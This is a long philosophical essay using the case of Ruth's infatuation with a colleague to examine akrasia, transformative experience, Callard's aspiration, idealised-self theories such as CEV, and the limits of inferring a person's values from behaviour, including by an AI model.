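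Hinchman builds on Karen Jones's distinction between tracking one's reasons and being responsive to them, which also requires monitoring oneself. He adds that people who monitor themselves can't simply remain in conflict with their own judgement. By this standard, Emily's main failure came before she left, when she kept discounting her unhappiness and never asked what was causing it.

But Hinchman's account doesn't ensure that the mistrust is well founded. He imagines another Huck, who decides that he ought to help Jim, can't bring himself to break the law, and abandons the decision. Hinchman thinks this could be praiseworthy reasoning, because he assesses a judgement's trustworthiness from the person's own point of view. Infatuated people may mistrust exactly those judgements that oppose the infatuation, so they could follow Hinchman's procedure and still have the affair.

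### Whether Huck thought he was doing wrong

Holton doubts that Huck had a best judgement to act against. When Twain read the scene aloud on a world tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck says of paddling off to report Jim that "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck is confused and is only carrying out an earlier resolution. Huck's guilty conscience afterwards doesn't show that he had acted against his best judgement, since he complains that it would have tormented him whatever he did.

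Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on how Twain meant the scene. But Holton also rejects her and Schroeder's other examples. He thinks moral blindsight, his term for acting for good moral reasons without being aware of it, is rare. He argues that people like to think well of themselves, so they look for creditable reasons for what they do. Sympathy also pushes them towards the corresponding moral beliefs, much as seeing something pushes them to believe it is there.

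Holton accepts that people often do the right thing against a mistaken judgement. His doubts also have less force in Emily's case, because her hidden reasons are unflattering, and few people are eager to discover that they lack the talent for their chosen career.

Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks how anyone can tell what an akratic person really judges. Both what people say and what they do are evidence, and perhaps they change their minds at the moment of acting and change them back afterwards. Tenenbaum's clearest case of akrasia is a divorce lawyer who knows very well that she mustn't reveal a client's secrets, gossips about them at a party and regrets it at once. If she had briefly changed her mind, she would have been no less irrational than if she had been akratic, because she would have dropped a well-founded judgement for reasons she knew to be bad, then returned to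 it without learning anything.

The argument works best when the judgement is stable and well founded, so it is harder to show that someone with a mistaken judgement was akratic. Emily's judgement was at least stable. If Ruth still thinks at the restaurant that she should go home, and regrets the dinner as soon as it is over, she is more like the lawyer than like Huck.

Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, suggests that one person can hold two best judgements at once. Someone who cares slightly more about family at home and slightly more about work at the office may think, as a compromise, "I ought to leave at nine." One morning, the part of them in control may have most reason to stay in bed until ten. Sebo argues that acting on that part's narrower judgement can be rational, just as a family member can rationally do what is best for themselves instead of for the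 family.

Ruth might likewise say that part of her has most reason to go to dinner. But Sebo adds that the parts of a person usually have strong reasons to keep to their compromise, because they have to live together. An extra hour in bed does little harm to the office self, but if Ruth's infatuated self ends her marriage, the rest of her will have to live with that for years.

### Testing whether a feeling responds to reasons

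Arpaly's argument supports Ruth's longing only if that longing resembles Emily's unease. Holton points out that someone who acts for a reason would have acted differently had the reason been different, which suggests a way to test the resemblance. Emily would presumably not have become so restless if the chemistry programme had suited her. The test for Ruth is whether her longing would fade if she learned that her colleague was careless with other people's secrets.

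Infatuation often seems to fail this test. The Marginalian quotes Tennov's remark that limerence "cements the reaction", whatever led someone to select a particular person. So Ruth's longing may have begun as a response to her colleague's apparent kindness and still survive the discovery that he isn't kind. The reverse can also happen. Raemon's infatuation faded within a week, although the other person presumably hadn't changed much.

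Limerence does respond to some facts, but they may be the wrong ones, because uncertainty intensifies it. According to Next Big Idea Club's *The Neuroscience of Romantic Obsession*, people can go on wanting someone they no longer like. If Ruth's longing grows when her colleague ignores a message and eases when he answers, it is responding to her uncertainty about him, which is no reason to leave her husband. The test therefore has to vary facts that would give her reason to leave or stay.

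A feeling that fails the test can still have value. Few people would fault parents for loving a child no matter what they learned about the child. But if nothing Ruth could discover about her colleague would weaken her longing, it is no evidence of whether he would make a good partner, so she can't rely on it as Emily could rely on her unease.

Another sign that a feeling responded to reasons is that the person can later state them, but this is weak evidence on its own. Holton notes that people who find themselves acting against their judgement often change the judgement to match, and that the psychologist Roy Baumeister found many examples among people who committed atrocities. Emily's explanation is more convincing because others could check it against her work in the laboratory, and because the facts she cites were true before she left. If Ruth says years later that her colleague understood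 her as nobody else did, her claim will be much harder to check.

A feeling also deserves more weight when more experience lies behind it. Emily's unease grew out of long exposure to chemistry. Ruth knows her marriage well, but knows her colleague mainly from the office. A persistent unease about her marriage would therefore deserve more attention than her longing for him, and so would any discomfort she felt in his company.

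### Deciding during the episode

Ruth is badly placed to apply the test to herself. She has to imagine, while infatuated, how she would feel if her colleague were different. She may find his imagined faults as easy to forgive as Elsie's admirer found Elsie's real ones. She may also avoid learning the facts that would settle the matter. If her feeling does respond to good reasons, she may not be able to say what they are until later. If Raemon is right that infatuated people become worse judges of their own self-control, she is also becoming less able to monitor herself when she needs to.

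Ruth can't use Arpaly's argument to decide what to do either. Arpaly denies that she is advising people to act against their best judgement, and nobody could follow such advice. If Ruth decided she ought to trust her longing, trusting it would become her best judgement. The argument is a way of assessing what people do, and Emily could apply it to herself only in hindsight.

Ruth can still treat a persistent reluctance to follow her judgement as a reason to re-examine that judgement. She could ask a friend who has met her colleague what he is like, or see what happens to the longing during a few weeks without his messages. If she has to decide tonight, she should follow her judgement, because it at least takes account of her husband and what happens afterwards, and she has no good evidence yet that the longing responds to anything she has left out. One of Raemon's readers is stricter, advising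 infatuated people to put very little trust in their favourable opinions of the other person, wait a few years, and make no decisions they can't undo.

However, a frightened person's judgement can be too severe. Suppose Ruth concludes that she must resign tomorrow and cut off everyone she knows at work, much like Sam's plan to become a hermit. If she can't bring herself to write the letter, she may be responding to an attachment to her job and friends that formed over years. Hinchman thinks that someone who expects to be unable to follow such a judgement may do better not to form it. Ruth could instead decide on something she can carry out, such as asking to move to another team. She could also ask whether she could resign if she had an equally good job waiting elsewhere, with friends already there. If she still couldn't, her reluctance is probably about him.

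## Values a person does not yet hold

Ruth's best judgement can draw only on values she already has. Valentine went further, arguing that people may have to make a mess of their lives to reach parts of themselves that they do not yet know they want to value. It is unclear whether such values exist before a person acquires them.

In *Too many cooks*, the philosopher Alex Horne (2022) imagines someone who would love Morris dancing, an English folk tradition. This person may already want whimsy, companionship and a taste of the past, but not know that the local troupe offers them. Or they may want none of these now, but would come to love them after joining. In the first case, they are only missing a fact, as Fred was about the diamond. In the second, they now have only a disposition to start caring about something new under certain conditions.

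Valentine's argument is stronger if Ruth already holds the values. If she has always wanted tenderness and has got used to living without it, she could learn something about herself as she is from her infatuation. A mere disposition to acquire new values gives her less reason to act. She would probably also come to love new things if she entered a convent or joined the navy, and that alone gives her little reason to do either.

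### Deciding without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks many of life's biggest decisions involve values of this second kind. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. You have one chance to accept. Your friends who have become vampires say they love it, but that you would have to become one to understand why. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence, because Dracula's bite may have changed what they want.

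Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes some of what they care about most. Tasting durian, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches people something new but rarely changes their lives. Becoming a parent usually does both, and so does falling in love for the first time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

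People normally choose by estimating how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that this method fails for a transformative experience if the person cares about what their new life would be like. They can't know how good that life would be for them until they have lived it, and by then they may judge it by different preferences.

An experience counts as transformative only if it is new to the person. Ruth was probably infatuated with her husband once, so she knows what limerence is like. She doesn't know what it would be like to leave him or to live with her colleague. Paul's problem therefore applies less to her longing than to where it might lead. The encyclopedia adds that love often changes people gradually, over coffee, then dinner, without any single step transforming them. Ruth might reach a life she could never have imagined without facing a choice as stark as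 Dracula's.

Other people's experience could help Ruth. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. You could rationally look inside without knowing what it would be like. But people who leave a marriage for someone new don't all report the same thing. Sarah Moss points out that averages can mislead. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. A woman who may decline it can't assume her own chance is one half. Similarly, Ruth can't rely on an average for everyone who leaves a marriage if people who decide while infatuated do worse.

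Paul replies that choosing by other people's ratings isn't authentic, because a person should judge for themselves what a life would be worth to them. There is some evidence that people share this concern. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked participants to choose between a partner rated the better match by a method they were told was accurate and a partner who felt right. Participants leaned strongly towards the one who felt right, and they saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. This shows what people consider an authentic choice, but not that such choices turn out well.

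Paul's own solution is to choose for or against what she calls revelation, which means discovering what the new life is like and who one becomes in it. She would advise Ruth to stop trying to calculate how happy she would be with her colleague and ask whether she wants to find out who she would become, and Ruth could rationally answer either way.

This advice leaves out Ruth's husband, who has a large stake in the result and may not care what she discovers about herself. Paul could answer that this is a moral objection and applies equally to any self-interested way of choosing. But revelation also doesn't help someone choose when both options would be transformative, as they might be if staying meant rebuilding the marriage after a confession. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on big decisions preceded Paul's, suggests being reasonable when one can't be fully rational. For example, a couple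 might live together before they marry, which makes the change less abrupt and easier to undo.

### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can have reasons to pursue a value before they fully understand it. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) quotes her definition of aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new.

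In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard gives the example of a student in a music class who listens to classical music partly because she wants a good grade. The student is embarrassed by that motive and is trying to become someone who listens to the music for its own sake. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning anticipatory. It is based partly on what she wants now and partly on a value that only her later self will fully grasp.

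Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, uses this idea to answer a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from those a person already has, it isn't really new. If it has no rational connection to them, the person has changed but did not bring about the change herself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, so the student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. This requires no backward causation, because her earlier desires and actions still cause her later love of music.

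On Callard's account, music is already worth loving, but the student doesn't yet love it. A machine might predict that she will, as it might predict her future weight, but it could not deduce that love from her present values. Valentine seems to treat the unknown values as already belonging to the person, which Callard's account does not support.

Callard also denies that a powerful first experience, such as a concert or a visit to a church, can justify committing to wherever it might lead. Years later, people say they had no idea at the time what was really valuable about it. By this standard, Ruth's infatuation might give her an inkling of something worth wanting, but not yet a reason to reorganise her life.

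To aspire in Callard's sense, Ruth would need at least a rough idea of the value she was trying to learn, such as being more open with another person. Callard doesn't think a young adult is aspiring if she travels round Europe to "find herself" without looking for anything more specific. Ruth would also have to work at learning the value, not just follow her longing. If she believed she already knew exactly what she would gain from a life with her colleague, Callard would call her project ambition rather than aspiration. And if she wants to learn openness, she might be able to practise it with her husband.

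Callard's theory also bears on Ruth's akrasia. Callard thinks a person can be torn between two ways of seeing the world that are so different that the reasons each provides can't be weighed together, and that people work to resolve this conflict through aspiration. So Ruth may be unable to weigh her longing against her marriage because she is still learning what one of them is worth.

This is hard to use as advice. Callard argues that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiring is a kind of learning and people can't learn what isn't so. Whether Ruth is aspiring therefore depends partly on whether the life she is working towards is worth having, and she doesn't know whether it is. The book review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects instead that Callard's aspirants have intellectual respect for their pursuits but no desire to engage in them. Limerence is nearly the reverse, since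 Ruth has plenty of desire but may doubt that its object deserves her respect.

Callard has spoken publicly about falling in love with someone else while married. According to The Free Press, she told her husband, they divorced in under three weeks, and she now lives with both her former and her present husband and their three children. Manov (2023), in *The aspirations of Agnes Callard*, connects the theory with these events and notes that Callard began her book shortly after meeting her second husband. The theory's merit still depends on its arguments. Someone applying it would assess such a decision by what the person was trying to learn and how they went about it, rather than by how quickly they decided.

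### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's approach is closer to ordinary decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that people can't be sure how an experience will change their preferences, but thinks they can estimate the chances from what has happened to others. In his view, they should then choose the option that scores best on a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves.

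Suppose last year's Ruth would score staying at 8 and leaving at 2, while the infatuated Ruth scores staying at 4 and leaving at 9. If she stays, her future self will score that life at 7. If she leaves, there is a 60% chance that her future self will give the new life 8 and a 40% chance that she will give it 3, for an average of 6. With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.3 for the present and 0.5 for the future, the totals are

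staying: 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.3

leaving: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.1.

Ruth should stay, but only by a small margin. If she moves a tenth of the total weight from her past self to her present self, staying scores 5.9 and leaving scores 6.8, so she should leave instead.

Pettigrew's method would make Ruth consider selves she might otherwise ignore, including the one who will live with the result. But it doesn't tell her how much weight to give her past selves, and that weight decides close cases. If she were infatuated, she could easily find a reason to give less weight to the self she was last year.

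Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty is that Ruth is choosing for herself. Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew's approach, like the parliament of selves, needs a common scale for selves with very different values. Infatuated people, for example, may simply give more extreme scores. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but the encyclopedia says it remains an open question whether any such comparison works.

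### An adviser the size of a galaxy

Pettigrew gives every self a share of the authority, while CEV gives it to an extrapolated self. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an extrapolated self can have this authority. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. This used to be roughly his best guess about value, and he still sees its appeal, since it explains how people can be wrong about what to want without requiring values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

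He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular part of its program. Its designers could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal had not changed. They would not need extrapolation to learn the goal, because they could read it in the program. Human values are a jumble of desires, habits and principles, which extrapolation is supposed to make coherent. On this view, a person's true values are whatever extrapolation produces, so nobody can check that it has preserved them.

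Carlsmith also thinks people underestimate how strange a fully informed self would be. To hold that much information, it might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says the result is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. The actual Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

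The actual Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but that doesn't establish that galaxy Joe is right. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have turned into an alien who started out as Joe. Under Yudkowsky's measure of distance, a machine would be cautious about steering anyone towards the mirrors. Carlsmith raises the more basic question of whether there is any fact about which Joe is right.

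A person's values can also change in questionable ways through less exotic means. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. They would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. In another example, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to think that nothing matters more. The machine acts on the same brain reward systems as travel, good food and romantic love.

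One test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked with any content. A speaker who could convince an audience of anything is suspicious. Ruth's infatuation would be suspect if she would have fallen for whoever sat at the next desk. But people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test would also fail to flag the novel if it persuades people only because of its content.

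Arbital's rule that only sound arguments may change a person's values would exclude the bliss machine, which offers an experience instead of an argument. But it would also exclude most of what people learn from love, travel and parenthood. If Paul is right, experience is the only way to find out what some lives are like. Extrapolating Ruth's values without such experiences leaves her ignorant of those lives, but including them may change the values the extrapolation was meant to be based on.

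### Who chooses the procedure

An extrapolation therefore needs some way of deciding which changes count. Carlsmith considers three.

The designers might use the same procedure for everyone, whatever each person thinks of it. The most plausible version is to give people all the facts, which would correct simple mistakes and leave them nothing more to learn. But people can't work out from facts alone how to resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. If Ruth can't tell from what she knows now whether loyalty matters more than passion, it is unclear how knowing more would help. The designers could add requirements such as empathy or a vivid imagination, but then they would be adding values of their own.

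Alternatively, each person's actual attitudes could determine the procedure. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he has the machine make people more like the people they wish they were. But people can be as confused about how to reflect as about anything else. Ruth may trust calm thought one day and her feelings the next. It is also unclear why her views about reflection should overrule her other values. Suppose she endorses a method of reflection and then finds that it would make her stop caring about her husband. She could reasonably reject the method for that reason, but she can't if her endorsement has already settled which method to use.

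That suggests asking what people would think of the procedure after idealisation, but this is circular, because finding out requires a procedure for idealising them. Requiring that people approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help either, since brainwashing can pass that test. If someone brainwashed Ruth into devoting herself to making paperclips, she would probably approve of having been changed.

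Yudkowsky tried to escape the circle by starting with modest improvements and letting each improved self guide the next step. One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended a similar approach of taking small steps that people can check as they go. This seems sensible for removing exhaustion or obvious ignorance. The reader conceded that even these steps involve value judgements, and that the method becomes less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems. Carlsmith adds that any checking process could itself contain mistakes, and that even if ten copies of him spent a thousand years checking each step, he would wonder why he hadn't used a hundred.

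### Why idealise at all

David Enoch points out that we have reason to prefer an accurate watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If there is no independent truth about what Ruth should value, it is hard to see why improving her as a judge would make her verdict count for more.

Sobel replied that an uninformed desire may not really be for its object. This justifies telling Ruth what her colleague is like, but not also giving her calm, empathy or consistency. Carlsmith asks why what people want when calm should count for more than what they want when passionate. Calm probably helps people estimate how long a relationship will last. But if nothing independent determines whether passion is worth more than security, the calm Ruth and the infatuated Ruth may just want different things.

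Raemon's warning mostly holds despite this. It is about whether an infatuated person can tell if a relationship will go well. Whether it will go well depends largely on facts about the two people, but it also depends on what they count as going well, and it is harder to explain why the calmer self should have authority over that.

Habits of thought that work in subjects with right answers may not work for values. Scientists prefer simple theories, presumably because the truth is often simple, but Carlsmith sees no reason to extend that preference to values if there is no truth for them to match. According to Sobel, critics suspect that philosophers choose idealisations to reach conclusions they already accept on other grounds.

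The extrapolated self does not have final authority, whether or not there is an independent truth about values. If there is one, as Callard's talk of learning suggests, the extrapolated self is well placed to know it, but Ruth could reject its judgment if she had better evidence. If there is no such truth, she still needs a reason to obey that self rather than another.

### The order of experiences

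A machine that had settled on a procedure might still get different results by giving Ruth the same information in a different order, because what she reads first can change how she judges what she reads next. Suppose it has her read one set of memoirs by people in long marriages and another by people who left everything for love. If she reads about the marriages first, she may come to admire loyalty and see the people who left as selfish. In the reverse order, she may come to admire daring and see the married couples as timid.

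The values a person comes to hold can depend on the experiences they happen to have. Philosophers call this path dependence, and it is common in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, follows her to Delaware, and ends up reading her favourite Stoic philosopher and spending time with libertarians. Had they met somebody else, they might have become a different person and been equally pleased with the result.

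The number of possible orders grows very quickly, and even ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders. A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar objection to CEV, since a machine could also improve a person's mental abilities in different orders. The commenter feared that if the machine considered every order, the results would almost immediately become too varied to be useful. Another reader was less worried because they hoped only for a tolerable outcome and didn't need a perfect one.

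Different paths of extrapolation might still lead to the same values. Two students who read the same mathematics books in different orders should end up believing the same theorems, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the reader admires. Nobody knows how far values converge in this way. Where they don't, path dependence adds to what Yudkowsky calls spread, and more computing power would only let the machine describe the range of possible Ruths more accurately.

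### Agreement among the selves, or a choice between them

One response is to act only on what a person's possible selves agree about, as CEV does with humanity. Carlsmith accepts that this can provide a lot of guidance. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about everything else.

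Ruth's possible selves would probably agree that she shouldn't leave her husband for a man whose character she has badly misjudged. They are less likely to agree on whether she should leave if she has judged him correctly. Agreement also depends on which selves are included. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants friends, health, stimulating work and, above all, to protect the environment. Her ideal selves might include a marine biologist, a climate scientist and a green-technology banker, but also a contented eco-terrorist. If the eco-terrorist is included, the selves no longer all agree that Greenie shouldn't blow up power stations. Excluding the eco-terrorist requires a reason that doesn't depend on a value Greenie may not hold.

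Horne considers letting the selves vote, and thinks some voting rule could produce a clear result. But Greenie could hardly ever work out how they had voted. Even if she could, the selves might have supported the winning option for contradictory reasons, and she might not care about the result. Horne also rejects automatically trusting the ideal self that most resembles the actual one. People idealise because their present views may be mistaken, so staying close to those views is not necessarily an advantage.

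Horne's solution is to let the actual person choose among their possible ideal selves. The person should do what their chosen self would want them to do, where the chosen self is the one they would choose to become if they could see them all. Horne compares this self to a trustee, who looks after someone's interests by using their own judgement instead of following that person's instructions. People make a similar choice when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike who they would have to become to succeed in it.

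Horne lets the actual person make the final choice, even though the idealisation was meant to correct that person's ignorance and inconsistency. Horne argues that the person chooses only among selves that are already informed and coherent, so every option is rationally permissible. Choosing also makes the resulting values less alien to the person who has to live by them.

Someone might also worry that Ruth could then excuse anything by switching ideal selves, for example by choosing a loyal one in January and starting to live like an adventurous one in March. Horne answers that by March Ruth has a new set of ideal selves, all based on a Ruth who has made a commitment and built on it. That set would not include an adventurous self that ignored the commitment.

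This answer works well for most changes of mind, but infatuation affects the person who does the choosing. Horne imagines Greenie looking over her possible selves, noticing the eco-terrorist, and realising with a rush that this is what she has been looking for all along. An infatuated Ruth might feel the same about the self who leaves. She may also choose differently on different days, and Horne admits that the solution fails if there is no definite fact about which self a person would pick.

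Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He recommends treating idealised selves as advisers whom people can trust to different degrees. One of his friends was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. In Carlsmith's view, people at some point have to create their values by choosing, instead of trying to discover them. He admits that he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

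### Being misaligned with several selves

Valentine says an infatuated person may be out of line with their own CEV, but this could mean different things if that person has several extrapolated selves.

Ruth is misaligned in a strong sense if every extrapolated self she could reasonably accept would reject what she is doing. Suppose she has organised her life around a calm that all of those selves would find empty. Her present reasoning, however good, would then serve the wrong goal, and Valentine's diagnosis would be correct.

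If her possible selves disagree, calling her misaligned is incomplete without saying which self she is misaligned with. Whether she stays or leaves, she goes against the self who would have done the opposite. She may have learned from her infatuation that she could become either of them, but not that her caution was a mistake.

Ruth could also be misaligned with an ideal she has chosen for herself. If she has decided to become someone who keeps her promises, the affair would go against that decision, even if another possible self would have enjoyed it. But she made the choice with the values she had at the time, and she may have reason to revise it if she learns something new. She can find out what her colleague is like, and how her husband would take the news, before she decides which self to become.

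## Inferring another person's considered values and acting on them

Ruth can at least ask herself what she wants. A friend, or an AI model she confides in, has to work it out from what she says and does. If they act on their answer, they may save her from a mistake or take over a decision that was hers to make.

### The same dinners, opposite values

Suppose a friend knows that Ruth has dinner with her colleague whenever he invites her. Ruth may value the affair and reason well, or she may value her marriage but keep choosing what harms it because she reasons badly.

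Both explanations predict the same choices. If dinner scores 1, going home scores −1, and Ruth always picks the higher score, she goes to dinner. If the scores are reversed and she always picks the lower one, she still goes to dinner. She would also go if she cared about neither option and accepted invitations out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of values. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed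 behaviour whatever the scores are.

Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes an observer who already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of Ruth's scores changes none of her best choices, but this is harmless. If she takes the only road home, nobody can tell whether she likes it, but they could find out by giving her a second road. New situations don't settle the matter when nobody knows how well she reasons, and neither do her words, since speaking is also behaviour. If she says she loves her husband, the friend still has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

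The result also limits how safely anyone can help Ruth. Her regret is the gap between the best outcome she could have got and the one she gets, measured by her real scores. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, some set of values would make the regret at least half the worst possible. In the dinner example, Ruth loses 2 points if the helper backs the wrong option. A helper who tosses a coin reduces her expected loss to 1 point whichever option is right, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

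Preferring the simplest explanation would not help the friend rule out the second one, however far-fetched most people would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a little code, so an explanation with exactly the opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler still, such as that Ruth wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and does it perfectly.

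A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and their arguments are qualitative. Their argument about reversed values is stronger, though it assumes a reasonable programming language.

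Yet people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, which they can't have learned from observation alone. If Ruth cries on the way home from every dinner, her friend may reasonably assume that people seldom want what makes them cry, but Ruth's behavior alone doesn't show this.

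### What later work adds

Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what is better for them and make random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. In the standard version, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in value between them. If Ruth accepts nine out of ten dinner invitations, the odds are 9 to 1, and dinner is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to her than going home.

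This works if her mistakes are random. But if she forgets every time how guilty she will feel the next morning, each repeated mistake looks like further evidence that she prefers dinner. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built specific errors into the model, including a tendency to overvalue whatever is immediate. When the manager plans to avoid an evening with her employee and then goes, an observer who allows for that tendency can treat her plan, as well as her lapse, as evidence of what she values.

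No model will capture all of a person's errors, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which departures from the standard models lead to faulty conclusions about someone's goals. They also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about goals, which were smaller when the models were more accurate. Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people err, but met serious practical difficulties. So a friend who roughly understands how Ruth reasons may still be badly wrong about what she values.

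Inferring Ruth's values is even harder if she is still learning what is good for her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner who makes mistakes at first but does nearly as well as possible on average in the long run. In general, an observer can discover only which action such a learner prefers in each situation, not how the other actions compare. The friend might learn that Ruth would rather stay than leave, but not how unhappy she would have to be before she preferred leaving. If her mistakes follow the standard random pattern, the friend can estimate her other preferences too, but the accuracy depends on how often she faces each situation, and people leave a spouse too rarely to provide much data.

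*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a more optimistic finding, that a richer model can use people's choices in economic games to recover the values behind them, in fine detail and with a measure of the uncertainty. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the model includes an assumption about how values lead to choices. But such an assumption is more plausible for someone dividing a sum of money than for someone who is infatuated.

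Even a perfect list of Ruth's preferences would leave out her reasons for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of someone who values honesty because it makes trust possible, a connection that a ranking of options can't easily represent. Without the reasons, it is hard to tell whether a change in someone's values is progress or an arbitrary shift. If Ruth starts to rank her colleague above her husband, the ranking is the same whether she has understood something about her marriage or become infatuated.

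### Whether there is a stable preference to find

Economists have had a similar argument about choices that vary with seemingly irrelevant things, such as which dish a cafeteria puts at the front. Many behavioural economists treat this variation as error and try to work out what people would choose without it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise this method, which they call preference purification. They think it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no evidence that this inner agent exists. Someone with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control might still find cake more tempting when it is at the front.

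If they are right, removing Ruth's errors might not leave a single answer. She could know everything about both men and, without making any mistake, still want her colleague when she is in a restaurant and her husband when she is at home.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to popularise nudging people towards better choices, answered related criticism from Sugden in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018). He pointed out that many cases are easy. A navigation app helps drivers who already know where they want to go, and many people with poor self-control say they want help with it. He accepted that the standard of making people better off by their own judgement is harder to apply when they have no clear preference beforehand, or when the help itself changes their preferences. Fred and his diamond are an easy case, but Ruth is probably a hard one, because she may later be grateful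 to a friend who persuades her, whether to stay or to leave.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further than Infante and his colleagues. It proposes that people construct their preferences as they go along, from memories, their social surroundings and their sense of who they are, so preferences are not fixed causes that an observer could infer. If so, Ruth might give one answer to her mother and another to her colleague, and each conversation would help to shape what she wants. The paper mainly argues that this theory explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, which is only modest support for it. Constructed preferences can also be stable. Ruth's commitment to her husband may have started with a social ceremony and lasted for years.

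### Finding the true self on one's own side

When friends decide which of Ruth's desires is the real one, they may be reporting their own values. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In one experiment, they described people who had changed in ways that either political conservatives or liberals tend to welcome, and asked participants whether each person's true self had emerged. Conservative and liberal participants were more inclined to say it had when the change was of a kind their own side tends to welcome.

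Knobe illustrates the problem with Mark, an evangelical Christian who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong and coaches other people to resist it. An observer might identify the real Mark with either his feelings or his convictions. If the experiment is a good guide, that choice will depend less on whether the observer generally trusts feelings or convictions than on which side of Mark they approve of.

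So a friend who admires fidelity may be sure that the real Ruth loves her husband and that the longing is a kind of illness, while a friend who thinks marriage stifles people may be just as sure that the longing comes from the real Ruth. Neither would feel that they were imposing anything on her. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers have to bring assumptions to the evidence, and these experiments suggest that people draw those assumptions from their own morals.

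The experiments don't show that such judgements are always wrong. Most people care about kindness and honesty, so a friend who assumes that Ruth does too will often be right. Yudkowsky's account of Fred and Steve also rests on more than a reader's disapproval of murder, because Fred himself believes that hatred is no reason to kill. But if a friend's only evidence about the real Ruth is that one side of her seems nobler, their judgement reflects their own values more than hers. They could check it by asking someone with the opposite view of marriage to look at the same evidence. If the two disagree about what Ruth really wants, neither should act as if they know.

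### Friends and genies

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people who want to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should defer to the friend. He reasons that people are too unreliable at extrapolating each other, and too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following a person's volition while that person protested. He allows exceptions, such as parents and their children.

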